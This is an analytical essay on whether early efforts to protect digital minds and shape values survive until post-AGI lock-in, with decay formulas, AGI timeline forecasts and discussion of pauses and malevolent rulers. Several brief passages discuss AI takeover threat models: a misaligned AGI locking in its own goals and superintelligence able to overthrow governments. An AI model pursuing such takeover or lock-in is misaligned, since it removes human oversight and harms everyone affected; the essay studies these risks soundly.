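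Powerful agents could make sure that moral arguments never change their plans. Forethought's 2026 paper on existential risk describes decision-makers who foresee that a moral argument would persuade them to give up their plans. They might arrange never to hear it, or irreversibly commit their resources to those plans. A civilisation that depended on distressed workers might do both, for example by forbidding research into whether the workers felt anything and signing permanent contracts for their labour.

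Others might allow only limited reflection. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken. Future leaders could tell their AI advisers to take as given a religion or the overriding importance of biological humans. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would either find open-ended reflection on the good confusing or see their more reflective selves as unwelcome strangers. In their example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner might expect that, after countless years of ethical thought, they would want to spend the money on someone else, but few people would change their plans because of that.

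An argument might persuade someone after long reflection but fail to persuade them now. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. If the full case for the welfare of some strange digital mind took a million years to understand, present rulers would have to take the conclusion on trust, and many might refuse.

Some people expect wealth to solve this problem. Forethought's 2026 paper describes an argument in which a person's utility is

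U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral goals. Each extra dollar of x adds less than the one before, while each dollar of y adds about the same. For example, let f(x) be 10,000,000 × ln(x) and g(y) be y, with both amounts in dollars per year. With $50,000 a year, this person values another dollar for themselves 200 times as much as a dollar for moral goals, and spends everything on themselves. Above $10 million, every extra dollar does more for their utility if it goes to moral goals. With $10 billion a year, they spend 99.9 per cent of it that way. If future people are millions of times richer than we are, even a faint concern for others could direct most of their resources.

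Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 per cent. Billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, about 6 per cent of that. This is evidence against the idea that a little concern comes to determine how people use their money once they are rich, though it is weak, because today's billionaires are still poor compared with someone who owns a galaxy.

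The argument also assumes that only moral goals can absorb unlimited resources. But a selfish person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to own as many galaxies as possible. Rivalry can also absorb unlimited resources. One person who wants to be the richest can be satisfied, but if millions of people want this, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all.

Even people who spend their fortunes on moral goals may have the wrong ones. Forethought's 2026 paper gives the example of someone who fills space with temples to their favourite god. If digital labourers had to build the temples, a devout owner could cause more suffering than a greedy one. Wealth makes large-scale moral spending more likely, which would help if the wealthy already cared about suffering, but it doesn't make them care.

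### What has moral argument achieved so far?

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but this may not mean they are close to sharing the same values. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these things are useful for almost any goal. A hedonist, who values pleasure, and someone who values the satisfaction of preferences both want people to be healthy. With enough technology, though, the hedonist might want to fill the world with undifferentiated bliss, in minds with hardly any preferences to satisfy.

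Social pressure also creates some agreement. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a defining practice until the US government pressured it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president reported a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. An AI company or a small state might adopt rules about digital minds under similar pressure, and abandon them once it no longer needed anyone's approval.

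The spread of democracy and equal rights may be weaker evidence for convergence than it seems, because people judge past values by modern ones and would see progress whatever direction history had taken. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the trend may have depended on who industrialised first and who won the major wars, or on the economic advantages of liberal societies, which might not last once human labour loses its value. Many oppressed groups also won better treatment by protesting, striking and organising. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't do this, and developers could design digital minds that never complain.

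Concern for all sentient beings has a long history but has had limited success. *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes*, a post on Magnus Vinding's website, describes Shantideva, a Buddhist monk who wrote a well-argued appeal for universal compassion around 700. Thirteen centuries later, most societies don't come close to following it. In the 19th century, Lewis Gompertz and J. Howard Moore wrote against the exploitation of animals before factory farming had begun. Moore predicted in 1906 that such views would become public opinion and law, but people went on to kill far more animals.

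These cases show that good arguments can exist for centuries without changing what most people do. They are weaker evidence of where extended reflection would lead, because few of the people who ignored Shantideva had studied his arguments and rejected them. Mahavira and Mozi had taught similar ideals more than a thousand years before him, and this agreement is modest evidence that reflection can lead towards compassion, at least among humans. But values can also get worse quickly. According to the same post, few Germans in 1900 would have believed what their country would do four decades later.

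### Would future agents want what we would want on reflection?

A more optimistic argument requires only partial agreement. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, compare the preferences of future agents with those we would hold after ideal reflection. The two sets could be parallel, meaning future agents want what we would want; orthogonal, meaning they value things we regard as neutral; or anti-parallel, meaning they value exactly what we would consider bad.

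Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future agents who care about moral reflection to be better at it than we are. These agents would probably be more intelligent, have more time, and inherit more advanced philosophy. They might also have machines that let one mind sample another's experiences. Their conclusions should therefore overlap to some extent with ours. If their values developed in some other direction, their aims would probably be unrelated to ours, since only a few of the vast number of possible aims are the reverse of ours.

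The same pattern seems to hold for suffering. Some people are sadistic or vengeful, but most would prefer others to be happy if they had to give up nothing for it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that societies have rules against hurting at least some others but no rules against helping them, and that most of the suffering people cause today comes from indifference or laziness. They conclude that future agents would probably create far more minds designed for happiness than for misery.

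That makes deliberate cruelty less likely, but indifference may be the greater danger. People built factory farms to produce cheap meat, not to hurt animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that side effects like these could outweigh everything future agents intend. They also warn that misaligned AI might be nothing like us, and that human intuitions might depend too much on their starting point to converge.

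DiGiovanni accepts that future people may understand ethics better than we do, and argues that this should make us modest about our own views but doesn't imply that the future will be good. Evolution favours creatures that find their lives worth living, and cultures that discourage reproduction tend to die out. Any civilisation that survives is therefore likely to approve of creating more life, and may underrate the suffering involved. More intelligence wouldn't necessarily remove this bias if everyone shared it.

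Conservationists don't want animals to suffer, but their preference for wild ecosystems could also spread suffering. Many people love wild nature, although large numbers of small animals starve or are eaten soon after birth. DiGiovanni considers a 0.0001 per cent chance that people spread wildlife, real or simulated, across the equivalent of a million planets. In expectation, that would add about as much wildlife as Earth has now.

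Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate whether humanity would relieve more suffering elsewhere in the universe than it created. They assume that future agents will devote 40 times as many resources to aims parallel to ours as to aims that oppose them. DiGiovanni considers 10 to 1 the highest reasonable ratio, because agents who want to help may create larger populations in which some members would suffer terribly. Changing this figure alone reverses the conclusion. Neither side can measure the ratio, and a person's choice of figure will partly reflect how they weigh suffering against happiness, which reflection might not settle.

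### Three agents who agree that suffering is bad

Almost everyone already accepts that suffering is bad, so little would change if agents converged on that belief alone. Suppose three agents all hold it, and each runs a separate civilisation with the same resources. Each could run a trillion digital workers, of whom 900 billion would be happy and 100 billion in severe distress. Or it could run 300 billion workers of a design that uses more resources per worker, all of them happy.

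The naturalist thinks that only living bodies can feel. The naturalist's civilisation cures every disease, abolishes farming and treats injured wild animals. It also runs the cheap workers, because the naturalist doesn't believe anything is wrong with them.

The accountant believes that all these workers can feel, and that one life in severe distress cancels out the value of five happy ones. The cheap workers are then worth 900 − 5 × 100 = 400 billion happy lives, while the humane ones are worth 300 billion. The accountant regrets the distress but chooses the cheap workers. If the accountant thought that one life in distress cancelled out seven happy ones, the cheap workers would be worth 200 billion, and the accountant would choose the humane ones.

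The judge thinks that no amount of happiness can compensate for severe distress, but makes an exception for criminals, believing they deserve to suffer. This civilisation runs the humane workers. Each year three million of them commit a serious crime, and each receives a sentence of 10,000 years of severe suffering, which is possible because digital minds don't age. Eventually 30 billion minds are being punished at any one time.

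| Agent | Can digital minds suffer? | Can happiness offset severe distress? | Do criminals deserve to suffer? | Digital minds in severe distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalist | No | Irrelevant to this choice | No | 100 billion |
| Accountant | Yes | Yes, at five to one | No | 100 billion |
| Judge | Yes | No | Yes | 30 billion |

All three would object to torturing minds for fun, so their shared belief rules out some s-risks. Whether further reflection would bring them closer depends on the kind of disagreement. The naturalist may be making a factual mistake that a better theory of consciousness might correct. But people who accept a principle may not follow it to its conclusion. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong review recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane. They argue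 that all three writers endorse principles that could make human interests far less important than those of animals or near-future AI, but then suggest fairly conservative measures.

No discovery about brains or computers would show that the accountant's ratio should be seven instead of five, but thinking about scale might change the accountant's mind. Forethought's 2026 paper suggests that making a wonderful society ten times larger doesn't seem to make it nearly ten times better, but that doing the same to a hellish one may well make it ten times worse. If the accountant came to share both intuitions, the humane workers would become the better choice once the civilisation was large enough. An accountant who trusted simple arithmetic more than intuition could reject these intuitions and keep the cheap workers at any scale.

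The judge's view might be the hardest to change. The judge could conclude on reflection that long punishments don't deter crime, but deterrence isn't the judge's reason for imposing them. Many people share the intuition that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and an agent who gave it great weight might reflect for a million years without giving it up. A campaign that convinced all three agents only that suffering matters would change nothing, because they already believe it. Influence over how they think about digital minds, trade-offs and punishment could change the number of minds that suffer by tens of billions.

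### What early influence remains?

Even if reflection determines what happens to suffering, early actors can still influence whether that reflection takes place. Forethought's 2026 paper proposes encouraging moral discussion before any lock-in and requiring major treaties on digital rights or space resources to come up for renewal. Early actors could also oppose technologies and contracts designed to shield rulers from moral arguments. Another danger is an idea so catchy that almost anyone who considers it adopts it and is then discouraged from thinking further. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such ideas to black holes.

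Reflection is unlikely to happen where it would help most. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the value of letting later generations decide not to settle space if they conclude that settling it would be bad. To use that option, those generations would need better values and knowledge than ours, a willingness to act against their economic interests, and enough coordination to stop anyone from settling space alone. But generations like that would probably have settled space fairly humanely anyway. Indifferent or malicious agents, who account for most of the expected harm, wouldn't consider whether settling space was bad. In one model, the value of the future had a 90 per cent range of −0.9 to 0.9, and this option was worth only 0.07. Promoting reflection among agents who would otherwise avoid it could therefore do more good than improving the reflection of those already committed to it.

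Early actors can also affect who takes part. Suppose 5 per cent of people would come to care deeply about digital minds after reflection. If one person chosen at random held all the power, there would be a 5 per cent chance that they would come to care in this way. A group of 100 people chosen at random would have a 99.4 per cent chance of including at least one such person, and even a small minority might be able to bargain for protections. Real rulers are not chosen at random, though, and ruthless people may be overrepresented among them. Wide participation is also not enough by itself. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority could ban things that only a minority values. Digital minds would also need someone to speak for them, particularly if their designers had made them unable to object.

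How much early actors should push their own values depends on how likely convergence is. If nobody converges with anybody else, gaining power may look like the only way to promote one's values. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who has a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold. This raises the value of the future from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of what it would be if that person controlled everything. If humans, AIs and aliens broadly converge, they suppose that the future has an 80 per cent chance of survival and would then achieve 10 per cent of its potential. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then add about as much value as the hundredfold gain in power. They think a dedicated person could raise it by more than that, so they recommend acting mostly as if broad convergence is possible. Someone whose main aim is to prevent suffering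 would need different figures, since survival also makes vast suffering possible.

Finally, early actors can influence the starting points. In the campaign example, c − d is the share of an early difference that survives reflection, and it doesn't have to be small. Suppose agents who begin with some sympathy for digital minds look for evidence of distress and grow more concerned, while agents who begin without it think the question is silly and never look. If c were 0.95 and d were 0.05, the campaign would keep nine of its ten percentage points. The values of the first AI advisers could matter for the same reason, because those advisers might choose which arguments people hear first.

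Influencing people's starting points can conflict with the aim of leaving them free to think. Baumann separates two effects of advocacy. It can offer arguments that help people work out what they would endorse on reflection, which almost everyone has reason to welcome, and it can simply promote the advocate's values, which other groups may resist. If reflective agents are likely to converge on concern for suffering, early advocates may only need to provide good arguments. But those may not be enough if agents' conclusions depend heavily on where they begin, and advocates will then be more tempted to choose the starting points for them.

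## Does lock-in come before early influence fades?

Early influence only has to survive until lock-in, because whatever is left of it then can last as long as the locked-in arrangements do. A rule about digital minds that would otherwise fade within two centuries could shape the next million years if lock-in came in 30 years, but would make almost no difference if lock-in came in 3,000 years. People who agree about how fast values change can therefore disagree about whether early influence washes out, because they expect lock-in at different times.

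### A race between two rates

Suppose early influence fades at a constant rate d per year, so that a share e^(−dt) of it is left after t years. Suppose also that lock-in arrives at a constant rate L, which makes the average wait 1 / L years. The probability of lock-in at around year t is then L × e^(−Lt) per year. Multiplying the share left at each date by the probability of lock-in at that date, and adding up over all dates, gives the expected share still present at lock-in:

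∫ L × e^(−Lt) × e^(−dt) dt = L / (L + d).

An influence with a half-life of 50 years fades at a rate of ln 2 / 50, or about 0.0139 a year. If the average wait for lock-in is 20 years, the lock-in rate L is 0.05 a year, and the expected share of the influence remaining at lock-in is 0.05 / 0.0639, or 78 per cent. The table also covers longer waits and other half-lives.

| Half-life of the influence | Average wait of 20 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
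|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 42% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 50 years | 78% | 27% | 3% |
| 500 years | 97% | 78% | 27% |

Only the ratio of the fading rate to the lock-in rate matters, so an influence that fades ten times more slowly is just as likely to last until lock-in when the expected wait is ten times as long.

The 3 per cent in the middle row comes mostly from the chance that lock-in happens early. At a constant rate, lock-in has about a 10 per cent chance of coming within 200 years, and those cases account for 94 per cent of the influence that survives. If lock-in were certain to come in exactly 2,000 years, 40 half-lives would pass first and less than a trillionth of the influence would be left. Anyone judging the value of early work therefore needs a good estimate of the chance of lock-in over the next century or two, which matters much more than the average wait.

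### What the formula leaves out

The rates of lock-in and drift are both likely to change. Lock-in may be nearly impossible before AGI and much easier afterwards, while drift may also speed up because machines' goals are easy to edit. Suppose AGI arrives in ten years, and the half-life of early influence then falls from 50 years to five. About 87 per cent of the influence would remain when AGI arrives. If lock-in took another 20 years on average, 23 per cent of the original influence would survive to be locked in, compared with 51 per cent if it took another five.

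The formula also treats fading and lock-in as independent, although one event could cause both. A coup that gave a small group permanent control might also abolish the institutions that had adopted the rule about digital minds. If the event that caused lock-in also destroyed the rule half the time, the expected share would be half what the formula gives, however soon lock-in came.

Lock-in may also happen in parts. Forethought's 2026 paper on existential risk lists several things that AGI could make permanent, including a world government, the legal rights of digital beings and the allocation of space. These need not become permanent at the same time. If one event 20 years from now settled 40 per cent of how digital minds would fare, and another 150 years from now settled the rest, an influence with a 50-year half-life would keep 76 per cent of its strength at the first event and 12.5 per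 cent at the second. The average, weighted by how much each event settles, is 38 per cent.

Finally, lock-in may never come. A one in three chance of this would cut the 78 per cent to 52. In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that constant change in the past is poor evidence of constant change forever, since a roulette ball moves wildly while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot. This is a fair reply to someone who infers from history that nothing will ever settle, but it gives less support to early influence, because nobody who nudged the ball at the start could have expected to favour a particular slot. For early influence to favour a particular outcome, the future has to settle while the effects of that influence can still be predicted.

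### When is the decisive moment?

Lock-in could be decided before anyone has the technology for permanent control, because a government might first reach what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". In a hypothetical example from Forethought's 2026 paper, a dictator uses ten years of secure rule to gain 20 more, reaches AGI within that time and uses it to make the regime permanent. The original seizure of power, perhaps decades before AGI, would then have determined who ruled forever. MacAskill thinks a government could probably reach escape velocity already, given how soon AGI may come.

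This reduces how long influence must last, but more for some kinds than for others. Suppose a faction takes power in four years and acquires AGI 20 years after that. An effort to keep that faction out of power has to retain its influence for only four years, and with a 50-year half-life it keeps about 95 per cent. But MacAskill adds that a group might at first secure only its own position and lock in specific laws later. An effort to shape the faction's policy on digital minds would then have to last the full 24 years, by which time 72 per cent of its influence would remain.

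MacAskill lists many historical purges to show that people will try to entrench their values. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Mary I burned English Protestants at the stake, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics and outlawed the Mass. The Khmer Rouge tried to purge Cambodia of its opponents. These cases are strong evidence that people try to entrench their values, but much weaker evidence that they succeed. Destroying rival values has often been easier than preserving one's own. Elizabeth reversed Mary's policy almost at once, and the Khmer Rouge lost power within four years.

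Rulers might also entrench themselves without grand ambitions. MacAskill expects rapid progress in AI to create dangers, such as cheap biological weapons and unusually persuasive ideologies, that would justify surveillance and other emergency powers. Longer lives would give rulers a selfish reason to keep those powers, because they would still be alive to enjoy them. Even people with good intentions might think it reckless to leave the future open, since neither democrats nor fascists would want to risk the other side taking over a thousand years from now.

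MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. A fall of a third could mean a one in three chance that events before 2100 settle everything, or a certainty that they settle part of it. MacAskill attributes most of the fall, or more than a sixth of today's variance, to events other than human extinction and AI takeover.

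If there is a one in three chance of complete lock-in by 2100, and the rate is constant, the average wait is roughly 180 years. An influence with a 50-year half-life would then keep, on average, about 28 per cent of its strength at lock-in. MacAskill offers the one in three figure as a judgement, without a calculation, and says he is not confident that the events he describes will happen. The figure also concerns the value of the future as a whole. The treatment of digital minds could be settled much earlier, or stay open long after the form of government was fixed.

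### Are ours likely to be the values that last?

Tomasik is much less optimistic that lock-in will come before early influence fades. Even if some civilisation eventually preserves its goals, they may have drifted so far by then that they would seem almost completely alien to people today. Tomasik points out that medieval European peasants might be horrified by modern sexual freedom, irreligion and equality between men and women, and that early Christians would probably call many liberal churches heretical. Competition might also push AI systems to improve themselves quickly, even if haste made their goals less stable. Tomasik quotes Hanson's 2018 remark that people may someday coordinate to stop values from drifting, but are probably not close enough "to even consider that today".

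This rests on Tomasik's doubt that, out of all the life there has been on Earth, people of the 21st century would be the ones whose values last. Tomasik calls this a generalised Copernican principle. Copernicus showed that the Earth has no special place at the centre of the heavens, and under the principle, people should not assume that they are special in other ways.

The Copernican argument is a sensible place to start, but its result depends heavily on what else we know. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, or about 10,000 generations. Someone who knew only that one of these generations would have its values locked in should give each a chance of one in 10,000. People today also have evidence, which no earlier generation had, that machines able to copy and enforce values may be close. If only three generations live with this evidence, and lock-in comes during one of them, the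 chance for each is one in three. If AGI arrives but lock-in takes another 30,000 years, about 1,000 generations will have had the same evidence, and the chance for each is one in 1,000. We therefore can't use the argument to show that the wait will be long, because its result depends on how long the wait is.

Tomasik also offers a psychological version of the argument. Someone who believes they are the smartest person alive is almost certainly wrong, because many people believe this and at most one can be right. Similarly, generations that believe their values will last forever may nearly always be wrong. The Nazis spoke of a thousand-year Reich, which lasted 12 years. This is a good warning against confidence, but we should estimate the error rate from people with similar evidence. Most people who think they are the best chess player in the world are wrong, but someone who has just won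 the world championship probably isn't. If lock-in ever happens, the generation it happens to could have used Tomasik's argument to dismiss it the year before.

The conclusion also doesn't show that early influence washes out, because one commitment could survive even if present values changed almost beyond recognition. Mammals have cared for their young and avoided pain for far longer than the 50 million years in Tomasik's example of the small mammal and its tail. But these traits lasted because selection kept favouring them, and they would probably have been common whatever any particular mammal did. If a rule against distress lasted for the same reason, the people who first wrote it down would have had little to do with its survival.

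### How soon might AGI arrive?

Most proposed routes to lock-in depend on AGI, though its arrival would not itself be lock-in. Recent evidence has moved many forecasts of AGI earlier. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured models by their time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's original chart showed it doubling every four months, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update showed that some abilities are still improving exponentially. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028.

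Measurement errors would change that date less than one might expect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. A systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size shifts the date by only about five months.

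A larger problem is that real work differs from test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with internal data from two AI companies on the length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. A constant gap of that size would mean a delay of about 21 months, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

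AI progress is also uneven. According to Newsroom America, METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI systems might therefore be able to enforce a rule about digital minds before they are any good at judging whether it is right.

Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that improving AI consists largely of well-defined problems with checkable answers, the kind on which models have advanced so fast in mathematics. He also cites METR's finding that Anthropic makes progress on such tasks at twice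 its rate of a year ago, mostly because of AI.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) go further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expecting that in 2027 there will be AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel (2026) hosted, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, a rapid feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, gave more than 50 per cent. Erdil doubts that better software could sustain the loop for long without more computers. His median date for full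 automation is 2040.

### From AGI to lock-in

How much early influence survives depends less on the gap between Patel's date and Erdil's than on how long lock-in takes afterwards. With a 50-year half-life, about 95 per cent of today's influence would remain in 2030 and 82 per cent in 2040. If lock-in then took another 20 years on average, 74 and 64 per cent would remain when it came. If it took another 2,000 years on average, about 3 per cent would remain in both cases.

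Forecasters have said much less about this second wait. Mowshowitz (2026) reports one closely related estimate in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano thinks that, if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. An AI or a small group with that power might be able to start a lock-in, but it would still have to defeat or outlast every other power and choose to make its values permanent.

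MacAskill's figures imply that AGI often won't bring complete lock-in soon after it arrives. In 2025 he cited odds from the forecasting site Metaculus of 77 per cent for AGI by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. If AGI reliably led to complete lock-in that quickly, the variance in the future's value should fall by something like 90 per cent this century, but MacAskill estimates that it will fall by a third.

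Lock-in may still come soon. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three, and expects many of the technologies that make values permanent to follow in quick succession. Space settlement might be among them. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output could send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it. If star systems are easy to defend, the first owners could keep them without any further plan.

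A reader of that summary asked what would happen if several immortal rulers or AI-run institutions held conflicting values and fought one another indefinitely. Natural selection might then continue among them, leaving the future no more settled than the course of evolution on Earth. So even if technology lets each ruler preserve their own values, lock-in also requires that one of them win or that the rivals reach a stable peace. Developers would also need to align an AGI reliably before using it to lock in a rule they had chosen, although a misaligned AGI might lock in its own goals much sooner.

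### Would slowing AI down preserve more influence?

Several of these forecasters want to slow AI development. Lifland and colleagues favour an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants to halt progress on the most advanced algorithms until security and alignment catch up. Forethought's 2026 paper suggests international limits on computing power and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, to give people more time to deliberate before making irreversible decisions. Erdil, however, thinks it is too early to pause.

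If a pause only delays lock-in, it reduces the early influence that remains when lock-in comes. A ten-year delay removes 13 per cent of an influence with a 50-year half-life, and half of one with a ten-year half-life. But a pause could also slow the fading. If it slowed lock-in and fading in the same proportion, the expected share of influence remaining at lock-in would stay the same. Some causes of drift, such as the retraining of models and the invention of new kinds of digital mind, would slow along with AI, but elections, staff turnover and changes in public opinion would continue as before. A pause would therefore probably slow lock-in more than it slowed the fading.

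The loss may still be worth accepting. A hurried transition to AGI could destroy much of what early actors had achieved. Suppose 40 per cent of their influence would survive a hurried transition and 60 per cent a careful one. If a ten-year delay loses 13 per cent of their influence to fading, 52 per cent would still remain after the careful transition. Delay also gives people time to find out which rules would reduce suffering. If someone's chance q of picking the better option rises from 0.55 to 0.6, the fraction of the benefit that survives their mistakes, 2q − 1, doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, which far outweighs the loss to fading.

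How a pause affects someone's influence also depends on who takes part. If only the most careful developers stopped, lock-in would come at about the same time, and their competitors would be more likely to control it. People who had spent years persuading the careful developers to protect digital minds would then have less influence over what gets locked in.

Forethought's 2026 paper also recommends that treaties on digital rights expire unless governments renew them. This would let later generations correct a bad rule, but a good rule could also lapse if opinion turned against it before a renewal. The surer a rule's supporters are that it is right, the less they will want it to expire. Someone who has just persuaded a leading AI company to adopt a rule has a motive to want lock-in soon, so they should be suspicious of arguments for hurrying.

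### Influence through the people who are there

A campaign can affect lock-in even if the public has forgotten it by then, because some of its recruits, Baumann argues, may help shape advanced AI or other pivotal events. This would matter even if society's overall values later returned to where they would have been without the campaign.

On this argument, each effect of early influence has to last only long enough to cause the next. Suppose a campaign raises public support for protecting digital minds from 5 to 10 per cent and also persuades 200 people to work on AI policy. Public support drifts back to 5 per cent over the following decades. If each of the 200 recruits has a one in 1,000 chance of helping to draft the treaty that governs AGI, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one of them takes part. If a recruit who takes part has a 10 per cent chance of securing a clause on digital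 minds, the campaign has roughly a 2 per cent chance of changing the treaty. AGI-based enforcement could preserve that clause after most people had lost interest in it.

Early influence that is passed on in stages still has to end in lock-in to last. If the treaty were an ordinary one, a later government could remove the clause as easily as any other, and the campaign's effect would fade. Passing the influence on in stages only removes the need for a whole society to stay concerned about digital minds until lock-in.

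Baumann sees it as an advantage that advocates don't have to predict which events will be pivotal, because their recruits can choose later with better information. Baumann also offers some encouraging evidence, tracing differences in values between present-day communities to a few influential individuals, such as the philosopher Peter Singer. But concern for suffering doesn't guarantee good decisions. Baumann notes that many animal rights advocates support preserving wilderness, which may contain a great deal of suffering. Recruits can also change their minds, or find that their employer's interests limit what they can do.

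Timing also limits the relay. A student who joins a movement in 2026 may need 10 or 15 years to be in a position to influence such a treaty. That might be soon enough if AGI arrives around 2040, as Erdil expects. If Patel is right about 2030, and governments settle the terms soon afterwards, most of the people who will draft them are already well into their careers. Baumann's suggestion of "shaping the values of the people who shape technology" would then mean persuading people who already work at AI companies and in government.

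## Does washing out erase early harm as well?

People who try to shape AI before lock-in may make things worse. Suppose they persuade an AI company to ban digital minds that report severe distress, and developers comply by building minds that suffer but can't report it. If competition, drift or reflection would eventually erase a good rule, they should eventually erase this bad one too. Early mistakes therefore matter less if early influence washes out.

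### The arithmetic of symmetry

Suppose an effort has a 60 per cent chance of producing one unit of benefit in the far future and a 40 per cent chance of producing one unit of harm. If nothing fades, its expected value is 0.2 units. If a fraction f of either effect persists, the expected value is

f × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.2 × f.

When 5 per cent persists, this is only 0.01 units, but still positive. An effort more likely to do harm would likewise stay negative. If good and bad effects fade equally, fading makes the expected effect smaller but doesn't change its sign.

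Fading can still change whether the effort does good overall. Greaves and MacAskill treat overall value as the sum of near-future and far-future value, with the far future starting perhaps a century from now. Suppose the effort takes money from work that helps people or animals today, which loses 0.03 units of value. Without fading, the total is a gain of 0.17 units. If only 5 per cent of the far-future effect persists, the total is a loss of 0.02. Once f is small enough, near-term effects determine whether the total is a gain or a loss.

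Fading also makes it less useful to find out whether an effort would backfire. Someone who knew this in advance would go ahead only in the good case. If nothing fades, that raises the expected value from 0.2 units to 0.6, but the gain of 0.4 shrinks to 0.02 if only 5 per cent of the effect persists.

All this changes if harm lasts better than benefit. If 5 per cent of the benefit persists and 10 per cent of the harm, the expected value is

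0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.10 = −0.01,

so an effort that was worthwhile before fading becomes harmful. With these odds, the sign changes once harm persists more than 1.5 times as well as benefit. If the two figures are the other way round, the expected value is 0.04 units, four times what it was when 5 per cent of both persisted.

Even a small difference in fading rates can matter if lock-in comes late. Suppose the benefit or harm starts at one unit a year, with a half-life of 50 years for the benefit and 60 for the harm. The expected yearly effect is positive for about 175 years and slightly negative after that. If nothing ever locks in, the early gains outweigh the later losses. But if lock-in freezes whatever is left in year 300, the expected loss is about 0.003 units a year from then on. Over a million years, that adds up to more than 3,000 units, compared with a gain of about nine before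 lock-in.

### Would cruel rulers hold power for longer?

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that people likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to have "dark tetrad" traits, and so to do things like torturing enemies for entertainment. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes the four traits: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for gain), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (a callous lack of guilt), and sadism (pleasure in causing pain). Hitler, for example, had the executions of the men who plotted against him in 1944 filmed, and enjoyed watching the film.

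These traits may prolong harm as well as worsen it. Machiavellian and narcissistic people often crave power, and Althaus and Baumann think they may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. The most dangerous ones are hard to identify because most tests for these traits use interviews or questionnaires, which a clever liar can pass. If such a person gained control of the world with the help of an obedient AGI and then uploaded their mind, nobody would be left to restrain them.

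Kinder rulers may be more willing to give up power. Althaus and Baumann count Juan Carlos I of Spain and Mikhail Gorbachev among the more benevolent autocrats. Both loosened the control they had inherited, and Gorbachev soon lost office. People with good intentions may also prefer rules that expire unless renewed. A rule on digital minds that expires every 50 years, with a 90 per cent chance of renewal each time, has a 35 per cent chance of lasting beyond 500 years.

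Fanatics are unlikely to allow such reviews. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines them by their absolute certainty, their division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and their willingness to use any means. They resist reflection and want to lock in their current values. Althaus and Baumann quote MacAskill's suggestion that the rise of fascism and Stalinism may have mattered more than the invention of nuclear weapons, because such an ideology only has to survive until lock-in.

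The historical evidence that cruel rule lasts is weaker than the evidence that it does enormous damage. Althaus and Baumann accept that malevolent leaders might cause only short-term harm, and call the evidence linking them to broader long-term risks fairly weak. Historians may also notice dark traits more readily in leaders who did terrible things. Much of what dictators built did not outlast them. After Mao's death, for instance, China's rulers replaced his programme with a far more pragmatic one.

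Immortality would remove the limit that death puts on a dictator's rule. The online post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* reports a strong intuition that the effects of actions wash out, often within years, but accepts that lock-in could become much more likely if dictators no longer died. This is a specific reason to expect one kind of harm to last, but it applies equally to the good done by a kind immortal ruler. The case that harm fades more slowly than good therefore depends on cruel people being more likely to seek and keep that position.

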